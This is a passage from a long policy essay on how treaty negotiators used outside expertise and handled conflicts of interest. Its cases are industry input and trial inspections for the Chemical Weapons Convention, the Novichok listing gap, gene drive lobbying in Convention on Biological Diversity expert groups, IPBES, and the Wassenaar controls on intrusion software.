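A ban that covered only observers would have applied to 203 of the 501 delegates in that count. Governments controlled the badges of the other 298, so a wider ban would require them to accept limits on whom they choose as delegates and guests. Barring all outsiders from delegations would have excluded BlackRock, an asset manager that was reportedly on France's delegation at COP31, but it would also exclude lawyers and scientists whom small island states can't easily replace. A rule that barred only people with a commercial stake would be fairer to those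 states, though someone would have to decide whether a bank or a technology company has enough of a stake to count. For technical accuracy, the best case is for keeping people with such a stake off the delegations that draft, while still taking their evidence in open sessions where delegates and other experts can question it.

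## Chemical weapons: industry helps design inspections

Negotiators on chemical weapons used companies' knowledge, while governments did most of the drafting. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or using these weapons. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Many of the chemicals it covers also have civilian uses, so inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) describes this monitoring of private industry as deeper and broader than any before or since.

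### Manufacturers meet the negotiators

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks from a UN research institute, explains that chemical companies took little interest until a treaty suddenly seemed within reach in 1986 and 1987. In August 1987, after years of resistance, the Soviet Union accepted that other countries could demand short-notice inspections that the host could not refuse. That October the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90% of the country's basic chemicals, announced its support for the treaty. It also asked for protection of trade secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry and warned that no routine system would be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions.

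From 1987, trade associations met the negotiators in Geneva several times. In June 1989, for example, associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Europe and Japan spent five days there, talking to each other and to delegations. Some governments also held seminars at home with companies.

The largest meeting was the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, which brought 66 governments and many company representatives to Canberra in September 1989. The United States and Australia originally wanted to discuss controls on trade in chemicals that could be turned into weapons. Many developing countries considered these controls discriminatory, so the hosts changed the theme to support for the treaty. The talks covered inspection procedures, trade secrets and how to destroy existing stockpiles.

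In Canberra, industry representatives who had previously disagreed about inspections collectively backed a chemical weapons ban for the first time. They spoke for 95% of the world's chemical producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. They also planned a permanent industry forum in Geneva to give the negotiators practical advice.

Companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Ralf Trapp, an official who contributed a chapter to Thakur and Haru's book, writes that industry wanted to protect its secrets and its trade, and to avoid bad publicity from any association with chemical weapons. Reports had recently linked European firms to Libya's attempts to make such weapons. Bernauer adds that industry's backing also helped governments, because it would reduce opposition to the treaty in national parliaments.

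### Practice inspections at working plants

Governments also tested the draft rules in real chemical plants, in exercises called national trial inspections. The Netherlands and Australia ran early ones, and in February 1988 the Soviet Union proposed running them on a larger scale. Going by the documents Bernauer lists, 18 countries had submitted results by the end of 1989, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and both German states. Egypt's *Report on the national trial inspection* (1990) and reports from Canada and India, which appear in a 1990 index of Conference on Disarmament documents, bring the total to at least 21.

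The number of inspections was higher because some countries ran several. The UK alone completed six practice inspections at government sites in two years, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

Most of the early trials took place at plants that made or used chemicals of intermediate risk, and they revealed problems that diplomats might easily have missed. Many modern plants switch between products, and it was hard to say which part of such a plant counted as the "facility" under inspection, so the model agreement for setting out each plant's arrangements needed rewriting. Inspectors could also learn a lot by auditing a plant's records, which might reduce the need to take samples. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that several reports stressed that disputes over secrets were much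 easier to resolve if the inspectors and the plant's staff got on well.

Some trials tested ideas that were not yet in the draft. West Germany worried that routine inspections would miss plants that had declared nothing, and proposed short, random checks across the chemical industry. It tried one in June 1989 and reported that a few hours were enough to show with high certainty that a plant was doing nothing forbidden.

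These results probably make the rules look somewhat better than they were. Governments were mostly inspecting plants in their own countries, presumably with willing managers, so the trials were a better test of whether an honest plant could host inspectors than of whether inspectors could catch a cheat. Still, the procedures proved workable. In the treaty's first five years, inspectors made more than 1,200 inspections in over 50 countries, although taking and analysing samples on site, an open question from the trials, was still causing difficulties.

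### What industry changed in the text

The idea of listing chemicals by risk came from a government. Sweden made a detailed proposal in 1985, before the regular meetings with industry began, and negotiators built their draft around it. Bernauer describes three lists, or "schedules", as they stood at the end of 1989:

| List | Risk to the treaty | Civilian use | Planned controls |
|---|---|---|---|
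| Schedule 1 | Very high | None or very small | Production limits, data reports and inspections |
| Schedule 2 (main group) | High | Small to large | Data reports and inspections |
| Schedule 3 | Moderate | Large to very large | Data reports |

Commercial interests affected how negotiators sorted the chemicals. Negotiators considered how toxic a substance was, what it could be used for, and how much listing it would disrupt peaceful activity. Government scientists also had a large part in the drafting. *The Australia Group at 40*, a commentary in Pearls and Irritations, credits Robert Mathews, the Australian team's scientific adviser, with drafting the schedules and the verification annexes.

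Under an early plan for the treaty, each country could make Schedule 1 chemicals only at a single small facility. The United States objected that this was unrealistic and would interfere with civilian work, especially in the pharmaceutical industry. The Soviet-led group first accepted an exception for one chemical that doctors use to treat cancer. In 1989 the two superpowers worked out more general limits. Laboratories could make less than 100 grams a year, and other approved facilities could make up to 10 kilograms a year if they declared it and accepted inspections. The finished treaty kept both figures. Bernauer traces them to talks between governments, so they can't be credited directly to companies, but the concern behind them was largely commercial. The change made the text more accurate, because the drafters had never meant to stop medical research.

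Soldiers also shaped managed access at least as much as manufacturers did. It applies when one country accuses another of cheating and demands an inspection. According to The Trench, a disarmament website, the accused country can keep inspectors out of parts of a site but not the whole site, and inspectors can still interview any member of staff. A company can therefore protect a secret process, for example, as long as inspectors have another way to satisfy themselves that the country isn't cheating.

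Greco describes how the UK tested a version of this at military sites, where inspectors chose a sample of places to enter. The UK concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning anything they shouldn't, even at sites where it stored nuclear weapons. This was useful evidence because several governments were reluctant to accept inspections they could not refuse. A decade later, the workshop proceedings *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) still included a chapter on the lessons of the British trials.

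Industry's influence is clearest in the rules on confidential information. Western companies had pressed for such rules since 1987, and France proposed an annex on them in 1989. A draft system for classifying information had four levels, and data at the most sensitive level would never leave the plant. Companies also strongly supported separate agreements for each plant, which would specify in advance what inspectors could see. Greco thought these agreements too expensive to use widely, and Sweden suggested dropping them.

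Companies were less successful at limiting the number of plants open to inspection. The European industry federation wanted the proposed random checks limited to Schedule 1 chemicals, but most Western governments thought the checks would be ineffective unless they also covered Schedules 2 and 3. Australia was still testing an inspection at a Schedule 3 plant in early 1992, according to Conference on Disarmament records. The final treaty opened larger Schedule 3 plants to inspection, along with some plants that make unlisted chemicals. Negotiators seem to have accepted industry's advice on how to inspect plants more readily than its advice on which plants to exempt.

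### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal means of checking whether countries comply, whereas the chemical treaty has some 200 pages of verification procedures, according to Thränert (2018). After the Soviet Union collapsed, other countries learned that it had run an enormous biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty. In 1995 governments started to negotiate a protocol with declarations and inspections, partly modelled on those for chemical weapons, according to statements at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the draft. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the text.

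The US drug industry said it supported a protocol in principle but objected to much of what it would involve. When negotiators circulated a proposal for "clarification visits" to facilities, industry leaders wrote to the president's national security adviser and two other senior officials to oppose it, as Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld.

Drug companies had plenty of opportunities to be heard on the biological protocol, and the draft went a long way towards meeting their main worry, which was confidentiality. Industry's help with the chemical treaty may therefore not fully explain why that treaty succeeded and the protocol failed. According to a paper comparing the views of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the drug manufacturers' association (PhRMA), the draft let governments take whatever measures they considered necessary to protect confidential information,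 as long as they made every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. Chemical companies had accepted much the same protection.

Biological weapons are also somewhat harder to monitor than chemical weapons, as Amy Smithson, an arms control specialist, told a U.S. Senate committee. Thakur notes that a biological programme is easier to hide inside legitimate civilian work. A limit in kilograms is reasonable for a chemical but makes little sense for an organism that can multiply from a tiny sample. Negotiators tried using the size of a site's fermenters instead. In one draft they had still not decided whether the threshold for some sites should be 100 litres or 1,000, which would presumably have made a large difference to how many companies were affected.

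US policy mattered at least as much. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, later called the chemical treaty "a second albatross around the neck" of the talks, because so many countries treated it as a model (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the United States rejected the draft partly because it was unwilling to open some activities to international scrutiny, even though their legality under the biological treaty was questionable.

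The timing also suggests that industry's opposition was not decisive. Drug companies were already objecting under President Clinton, but his officials kept negotiating. The United States rejected the draft only after a new administration took office in 2001. If the companies had backed the protocol, the government would have lost one argument against it, but it would still have had its own secrets to protect and doubts about whether inspections would work. In the chemical talks, by contrast, Thakur considers American leadership crucial, and the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections before most of the trials took place.

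Industry's participation therefore explains the quality of the chemical inspection rules better than it explains why governments agreed to inspections. It might have improved the biological rules too. After the protocol failed, CSIS, a Washington think tank, recruited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug and biotechnology companies to plan trial inspections. These volunteers may not have been typical of their industry, but they evidently thought the technical problems were worth working on.

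### The nerve agents missing from the lists

The lists that governments adopted for the chemical treaty left out the Novichoks, a new class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Consulting industry could not have closed this gap. Trapp writes that both superpowers were looking for new agents during the negotiations. Governments that knew about such work had strong reasons to keep quiet, and the companies in Canberra could hardly have suggested adding chemicals they had never heard of.

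The negotiators had partly guarded against this. According to Trapp, they chose a broad definition of chemical weapons in part because they knew some countries might be developing weapons in secret. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, so Novichoks were illegal from the start. But the strictest rules on declarations and inspections apply only to Schedule 1, so a country did not have to report making small amounts of Novichoks for research, although it would have had to report a listed nerve agent.

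In this case commercial interests may have made the text slightly worse. Negotiators had considered a fourth list, for highly toxic substances that nobody was using as weapons but someone might in future. Western governments disliked it because it could have exposed a lot of pharmaceutical and chemical research to intrusive inspections, and negotiators dropped it. The list might have brought inspectors closer to plants that could make new agents. It would probably not have uncovered the Novichoks, because a government hiding a weapon was unlikely to declare the laboratory developing it.

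In 2018 attackers in England used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding such agents to Schedule 1. Changing the lists does not require a full treaty amendment. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, can recommend a change, and it takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. The council approved the proposal by consensus in January 2019, but the Arms Control Association reported that Russia dissociated itself from the decision and called the proposal politically motivated.

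Russia had a competing proposal to list other chemicals. It changed its position once the other governments accepted a version of that proposal, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* explains. In November 2019, all the parties adopted the additions, which included the Novichoks and a second class of agents. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes this as the first change to the lists.

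The correction took 13 months from proposal to adoption, plus 180 days to take effect, which is fast compared with the Doha Amendment's eight years. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) treats it as an important example of cooperation while governments were accusing one another of breaking the treaty. But the treaty had been in force for 22 years by the time the correction was adopted, and a quick procedure for fixing errors is of little use while the people who know about an error keep it secret.

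### Scientific advice and the vetting of campaign groups

For less secret matters, the OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of experts who advise its Director-General. Much of the Board's work concerns details that the treaty's drafters could not settle in advance. *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a short history, says that the Board advised on "low-concentration limits" for some Schedule 2 chemicals. A company does not have to declare a mixture if its concentration of a listed chemical is below the limit. If the limit is too low, companies have to report harmless products, and if it is too high, someone could avoid reporting by diluting the chemical.

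The Board has recently turned its attention to AI, which could help both inspectors and people trying to make weapons. In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat (OPCW, 2025). On the Board's recommendation, the Director-General then set up a temporary working group, which began work in January 2025. Its four subgroups dealt with predicting and making chemicals, the reliability and protection of data, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group's second meeting, in Shanghai in June 2025, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025).

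The group published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March 2026. An OPCW presentation (2026) the following month lists the questions the group considered, including what AI newly makes possible, which tools could help the organisation and what signs might reveal misuse. The Board can alert governments to such developments much sooner than a five-yearly review conference could. But it would presumably find it as hard as anyone else to detect a weapons programme that a government was concealing.

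Campaign groups find it harder to be heard. Under guidelines from 2013, they must apply to attend each annual conference of the treaty's parties. The OPCW's staff compile a list of applicants, which governments then vet through the General Committee, according to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties*. Some groups have been turned away although they seemed to meet the criteria, and campaigners complain that nobody tells them why. That makes it hard to improve the next year's application.

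Even NGOs admitted to a review conference can be excluded from the drafting. At the 2018 conference, a committee worked on the draft text for almost 17 hours over six meetings, without NGOs in the room. Its chair called the work "open and transparent", but CBW Events, which reports on these conferences, doubted that the excluded groups would agree. In the *Joint statement on NGO participation* (2023), a large group of governments, including the United States and the UK, argued that NGOs contribute critical expertise and that the conference should hear from a wide range of them. Campaigners were still asking for better access in Walker's *NGO Statement on Civil Society Participation and Transparency* (2024), and Roul and Sharma made a similar appeal in *NGO Statement on Improving Interactions between Civil Society and the OPCW* (2025).

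The resulting loss of technical accuracy in the treaty is hard to estimate because nobody can know what the rejected groups would have contributed. Chemistry experts can usually reach the OPCW through governments, industry or the Board, but local knowledge is more likely to be missed. In February 1989 the Soviet Union finished building a plant at Chapayevsk, in an already badly polluted area, to destroy its chemical weapons. Residents reportedly objected on environmental grounds, and by September the government was planning to use the plant only for training.

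## Biodiversity: expert groups on synthetic biology and their conflicts of interest

Chemical companies advised the weapons negotiators openly, as an industry with its own interests. In the UN's talks on synthetic biology, it can be harder to tell whom an expert represents, because the same university scientist may develop the technology, sit on a UN advisory group and help organise lobbying. The talks take place under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country has joined, though not the United States, where much of the research happens.

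Synthetic biology means designing or redesigning living things with engineering methods. For example, researchers can design a stretch of DNA on a computer, order it from a manufacturer and insert it into yeast so that the yeast produces a drug ingredient.

The most disputed application is the gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in some designs to nearly all, so the change can become common even if it harms the animals that carry it. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, hopes to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that transmit malaria. But a mistake would be hard to undo once the animals were breeding in the wild, and mosquitoes can cross national borders.

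### From online forum to decision

When governments want advice on a subject such as synthetic biology, they set up an ad hoc technical expert group for a limited time. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Operations of the Convention*, the secretariat selects the members from governments' nominations after consulting the Bureau, a small committee of government representatives that steers the convention's scientific advisory body. Observer organisations can also nominate experts. The group receives material from an open online forum. Before the 2017 meeting, for instance, the secretariat compiled the references that forum participants had cited on the safe handling of modified organisms.

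| Stage | Who takes part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Online forum | Anyone whose application succeeds | Comments and references |
| Expert group | Nominated specialists | A report with conclusions |
| Scientific advisory body | Government delegates, with observers present | A draft decision, with disputed words in brackets |
| Conference of the parties | Governments | An adopted decision |

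In the third stage, governments negotiate as members of the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice, although its name suggests a panel of scientists. Unlike the IPCC's authors, the convention's experts have no recognised role in the negotiation once they have handed in their report.

Governments have been cautious about the experts' definition of synthetic biology. In 2016 they called it "useful as a starting point" and welcomed the group's other conclusions as a basis for further discussion, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the ad hoc technical expert group on synthetic biology* (2017). The definition describes the field as a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology, but doesn't specify where ordinary genetic engineering ends. In May 2026, a later expert group was still struggling to decide which applications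 count as synthetic biology. The vagueness does less harm than it might because many of the organisms in question are also "living modified organisms" under the Cartagena Protocol, the convention's agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms.

### The 2017 emails

In December 2017, a day before the expert group met in Montreal, campaigners published a set of documents that they called the Gene Drive Files. Vice puts the number of files at more than 1,200. Third World Network and Edward Hammond, a biosafety activist who had resigned from the expert group, had requested them from two American universities.

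The emails showed that a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, had recruited scientists to the online forum, coordinated replies to posts that criticised gene drives, and sent participants "points you may wish to address". Friends of the Earth's *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives* reports more than 65 recruits, including officials from the Gates Foundation and from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Campaigners also accused three members of the expert group of working with the firm. GMWatch's *Gates Foundation hired PR firm to manipulate UN over gene drives* (2017) names them as Paul Freemont of Imperial College London, Todd Kuiken of North Carolina State University and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute.

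In *Is there really a covert manipulation of U.N. discussions*, Cohen (2017) collected replies from several people involved. Kuiken said that anyone could apply to join the forum, so nobody could influence it covertly. He had invited gene drive researchers he knew, and didn't see why anyone would want to keep scientists out of the conversation. Friedman said that the other side was also "extremely well organized", and cited a call for a moratorium signed by 170 organisations. An editorial in *Nature* dismissed the emails as mostly mundane. Hammond answered that the process was not meant to involve a "back office" that constantly assessed the discussion and told people what to say. Nina Holland of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accepted that NGOs organise too but said they never have this much money.

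The Gates Foundation had given Emerging Ag $1.6 million to promote awareness and acceptance of possible gene drive applications. Campaigners described this as payment for influencing the UN. Isabelle Coche, a vice-president at the firm, told Cohen that it had received the contract only that August and had begun organising scientists long before, on behalf of Target Malaria. The Gates Foundation also funds Target Malaria, so its money probably supported the earlier work too.

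Kuiken was right that the forum was open, and the convention would have received worse advice without the people who build gene drives. But readers of the forum could not see who was suggesting what participants should write. Agreement among 65 specialists is weaker evidence if they all received the same pointers than if they reached their views independently, even when each of them sincerely agrees. Readers can allow for an interest they know about. For example, *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review of the convention's work, lists only BASF, a chemical company, as its authors' affiliation.

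The expert group's members were in a more awkward position than the other participants because they had helped arrange a discussion from which they would later draw conclusions. The emails came out before the group had met, so they could not show whether this affected its advice. They also don't establish that anyone put a false technical claim into the forum.

The following year, Corporate Europe Observatory (2018) described a similar effort by another organisation, PRRI, which organised contributions to the online consultations, held preparatory meetings and supplied a "backup team" for delegates at official sessions. Regulators from Canada, Brazil, the UK and elsewhere were involved, which suggests that some governments receiving the advice had also helped to prepare it.

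### The 2018 rules on conflicts of interest

In November 2018 governments adopted decision 14/33, which Intellectual Property Watch (2018) calls their first decision on conflicts of interest in expert groups. The emails may have added some urgency, but several other treaties and UN bodies already had such rules, so governments might well have adopted them anyway.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest* defines a conflict of interest as any current circumstance that could lead someone to reasonably doubt an expert's objectivity, or that could give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. It distinguishes this from bias, which is a strongly held view that the expert does not stand to gain from personally. For example, a botanist who opposes gene drives on principle has a bias, but it is harder to classify a campaigner whose salary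 depends on opposing them.

Every nominee must fill in a disclosure form before the selection. The secretariat reviews the forms, and the Bureau decides who gets a seat. It can still appoint someone with a conflict if the group would otherwise lack the expertise it needs, on three conditions:

- the interests in the group balance each other
- the group, and any member of the public who asks, can find out about the conflict
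- the expert agrees to try to be objective, or to withdraw where that isn't possible

This exception makes sense for a young technology, because barring everyone with a stake in gene drives might exclude most of the people who have built one.

The procedure would have dealt with only part of what the emails revealed. It applies to members of expert groups but not to the online forum. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives* reports that Third World Network criticised this gap at the time. The procedure also doesn't treat employment at a public university as a sign of a conflict. The form lists private-sector research money as an example of a financial interest but doesn't mention military grants, although a careful nominee would presumably disclose one under the general duty to report anything that might seem to affect objectivity.

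By April 2024 the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity had applied the convention's conflict-of-interest procedure to eight expert groups and, exceptionally, to four informal ones. The convention's *Report on the implementation of the procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts* (2024) describes at least four cases. In two, nominees declared an interest and did not get a seat. In another, members of an informal group withdrew from discussions of particular matters.

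The remaining case exposed a weakness. A nominee to a risk assessment group did not mention his affiliation with a research organisation on his form. The affiliation appeared in his nomination letter, along with a description of a relevant project that the organisation managed. He got a seat. An NGO later asked the secretariat about him, received a copy of his form and, together with other groups, formally objected. The chair then reached an understanding with him and the objectors on how to manage any conflict of interest.

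The secretariat admits that it has no established way to check whether the forms are complete or accurate. In this case, it already had the letter containing the information missing from the form, but outsiders reported the problem. They could do so because they knew to ask for the form. Publishing every form by default would make such checks easier.

### What governments decided about gene drives

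The 2018 conference also adopted a text on gene drives, in decision 14/19. It calls on governments to take a precautionary approach, but does not impose the moratorium that campaigners had wanted. Under the decision, governments should consider releasing gene drive organisms, even experimentally, only after a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case and with measures in place to limit harm. "Where appropriate", they should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who could be affected.

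The expert group had concluded that, given the uncertainties, consent might be warranted when a release could affect these communities' knowledge, livelihoods or use of land and water. Governments noted that conclusion and went further, making consent one of the conditions for a release. But they also added qualifications about national circumstances and law, which make the condition easier to avoid.

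The wording is a fairly accurate statement of what specialists knew. It acknowledges the uncertainty and doesn't imply that experts agreed gene drives were either safe or too dangerous to try. It is less useful as a guide to action, because it doesn't specify what makes a risk assessment sound, and in 2018 nobody had experience of a wild release to draw on.

The detail was left for guidance under the Cartagena Protocol. In 2018 its parties set up a process for deciding which topics in risk assessment might need further work, and a new expert group on risk assessment met in 2023 and 2024. Governments therefore choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. In their 2024 decision on the subject, the protocol's parties noted the conclusions of the synthetic biology experts "where appropriate" (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024). That phrase lets each government decide which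 conclusions to accept.

### From Cali to Yerevan

Someone also has to notice when a text on a fast-moving technology becomes outdated. In 2018 governments agreed that this required regular horizon scanning (a systematic search for new developments), monitoring and assessment. They set up a process for it in 2022, over Brazil's objections. According to Third World Network, Brazil had said there was "no urgency to discuss this matter" and wanted to wait two years.

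The process did not last long in that form. The experts who ran it called for in-depth assessments of certain topics, but governments dropped the idea at the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, after strong opposition. Writing for Third World Network, which wants stricter regulation, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) call the resulting decision "disappointingly hollow" in *COP16*. They report that governments did not explicitly continue the horizon scanning, and that some had tried to end it. A new expert group would continue assessing the technology on a smaller scale.

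At Cali in 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity instead gave priority to helping countries build their capacity in synthetic biology, share knowledge and gain access to the technology. Decision 16/21 ordered an action plan for this. Many developing countries want this help, and a country without laboratories or trained staff can't do much with an assessment of someone else's invention. Groups disagree about what the capacity should be for. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) calls for countries to be able to research and use these tools. Third World Network wants the plan to concentrate on assessing and regulating them. Help with assessment and regulation seems more valuable for technical accuracy, because a country that can run its own risk assessment is better able to question an outside expert, though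 the same training could serve both purposes.

Governments also asked for an independent scientific study. According to a note by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026), the secretariat commissioned it from the Brazilian Association of Bioinnovation, which represents companies in the field, and two Brazilian industrial research institutes. The secretariat says that it takes steps to avoid conflicts of interest when it commissions studies, but the 2018 procedure covers only expert groups. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) calls for extending it to consultants. That would be reasonable, because consultants who write a study can shape what an expert group reads as much as one of its members can. This study received at least some outside scrutiny, since 15 governments and 11 organisations commented on the draft.

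The new expert group met in May 2026. Its task included identifying the benefits of synthetic biology and the possible positive and negative effects of the latest developments, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026). The group identified five topics as new enough to deserve priority, including the use of AI and computational biology. Each side found support in the group's work. The gene drive researchers' network cited the experts for the claim that synthetic biology has "vast, cross-cutting benefits", while Third World Network welcomed their report as a "reality check".

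When the scientific advisory body met that summer, delegates ran out of time and sent a heavily bracketed draft to the October conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The draft's first paragraph, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), left open whether governments would adopt the action plan or merely take note of it, and whether to call it voluntary. A proposal for the expert group to meet in person before the 2028 conference was also in brackets. Better evidence about gene drives would not have settled these disputes, which were about how much weight to give the plan and whether to keep paying for advice.

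Governments in Yerevan agreed on nearly 50 decisions, including on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that much of the argument at the conference was about money for protecting nature, and that neither of these two subjects was central.

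The convention can correct its texts quickly because a conference can replace an earlier decision without waiting for governments to ratify an amendment. This depends on regular information about what has changed. Since 2018, governments have repeatedly reopened the question of who should supply that information and how often. They have also set aside advice drafted by experts. In Cali, they set aside a request to look more closely at the technology.

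### Company scientists at IPBES

IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, advises governments separately. Like the IPCC, it assesses published research and uses line-by-line approval. In 2014, when it began an assessment of bees and other pollinators, critics objected to conflicts of interest because the authors included scientists from Bayer and Syngenta, which make insecticides that may harm bees.

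Company scientists know a great deal about how insecticides are tested, and much of the data comes from their employers. But authors also decide which studies to trust and how confident the conclusions should sound, and the companies' products depended on those judgements. The finished assessment, which governments approved in 2016, still concluded that insecticides can kill pollinators or harm them in subtler ways. The company authors evidently did not keep that finding out, though nobody can say what the report would have looked like without them.

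IPBES adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2015. Experts submit disclosure forms to a special committee, which evaluates them and reports to governments at each plenary session. By 2024 the committee had added several steps. Selected experts must now sign a statement that they serve as individuals and don't represent any organisation's views. Authors also receive a summary of the policy and hear about it at their first online meeting. Under the biodiversity convention, the secretariat and a Bureau of government representatives do the same work alongside many other duties. A dedicated committee is probably more consistent, but it too relies heavily on what experts choose to declare.

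The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has more flexible conflict-of-interest rules for its technical panels. A member with a conflict may have to stay out of decisions on a topic but still join the discussion, or may have to stay out of both. Even a member who has withdrawn completely may answer questions if the panel asks. Under a similar rule, a pesticide chemist could explain how a company tested its product while others judge the results.

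## Defining hacking tools and computer crime: the Wassenaar controls and the UN cybercrime convention

Criminals and defenders often use the same hacking software, so negotiators can't separate the two uses by quantity, as negotiators on chemical weapons partly could with medical research and weapons production. A company may pay someone to attack its own network and report the weak points, and independent security researchers look for flaws in products so that the makers can fix them. A rule that describes only what a program or person does to a computer will probably cover these people as well as thieves and spies.

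Governments have faced this drafting problem in two international texts. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that coordinated their export controls, met in closed session and added products related to "intrusion software" to its control lists. Between 2022 and 2024, UN member states negotiated the Convention against Cybercrime and admitted companies and campaign groups to the formal sessions. Security researchers objected to both texts for much the same reason. Governments eventually changed large parts of the Wassenaar text, but researchers have had almost no success in changing the convention.

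### What the 2013 controls covered

The British and French governments proposed the controls after the Arab Spring, when it became clear that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Privacy International and other campaign groups pressed the British government to restrict such sales. These groups helped set the goal, but governments decided how to define what the controls covered. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending an item abroad, and each Wassenaar member applies the shared lists through its own law.

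A draft US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), gives the full definition. It covers software built or altered specifically "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'". Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls, and protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it follows instructions from outside.

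Governments put products specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software on the control list, along with the technology needed to develop such software, but not the software itself. They probably chose this design to regulate spyware vendors without making researchers apply for a licence whenever they exchanged a sample of malicious code. But the definition did not depend on who used the software or whether the computer's owner had agreed, so it also covered a lot of defensive work. The table shows how the controls applied to some ordinary items before and after governments revised them in 2017.

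| Item | 2013 wording | After the 2017 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware kit for police or intelligence agencies | Covered | Covered |
| Product for testing a client's network | Covered, according to US officials | Unclear in some cases |
| Details of a flaw, sent abroad to someone who can fix it | Covered | Exempt |
| Technical analysis that defenders share during an attack | Covered | Exempt |
| Program that only installs ordinary updates | Arguably covered | Exempt |
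| Debugger, which programmers use to find faults | Excluded by name | Excluded by name |

The last row suggests the drafters knew about the problem. Besides debuggers, they excluded reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking or recovering equipment, but these exceptions don't protect products that nobody thought to list.

In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, Privacy International reports that officials who had worked on the controls told it they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools. The US draft rule nevertheless covered network-testing products and companies' unpublished research on vulnerabilities. The officials who had to apply the text therefore read it more broadly than some of its drafters did, which is a fairly good sign that the definition had failed.

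### Four years to a correction

Specialists outside government pointed out the mistake early. In July 2014, seven months after the Wassenaar meeting, three computer scientists warned that the definitions put both research and defence at risk (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"*). A commentary on Just Security, a law and policy website, predicted that governments would struggle to write regulations that covered FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, but not automatic updaters or information about vulnerabilities. Other members put the controls into their national rules anyway, and the EU's have applied since 2015.

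The United States took longer, and in May 2015 it published its draft rule for public comment. US law did not require a comment period, because the rule concerned foreign affairs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, admitted that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS". It asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research and their ability to protect networks.

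The bureau received almost 300 comments. A later notice, the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), groups the main objections under three headings. Many commenters said the controls were too broad and "failed to accurately describe the items intended for control". Many also expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and many thought the control on technology could cripple research.

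Some of the trouble came from the American draft rule rather than the Wassenaar text. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada, made no exception for security research, and set a policy of normally refusing licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. A more lenient rule would have drawn fewer complaints, but Hinck reports that security companies also objected to the international definition.

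Some supporters of spyware controls also criticized the rule. In joint comments with other groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described the evidence that spyware exports had led to human rights abuses. But EFF (2015) warned about the rule's effect on research and testing tools, and recommended ways to narrow it. Criticism from people who wanted controls was harder to dismiss as an industry protecting its sales.

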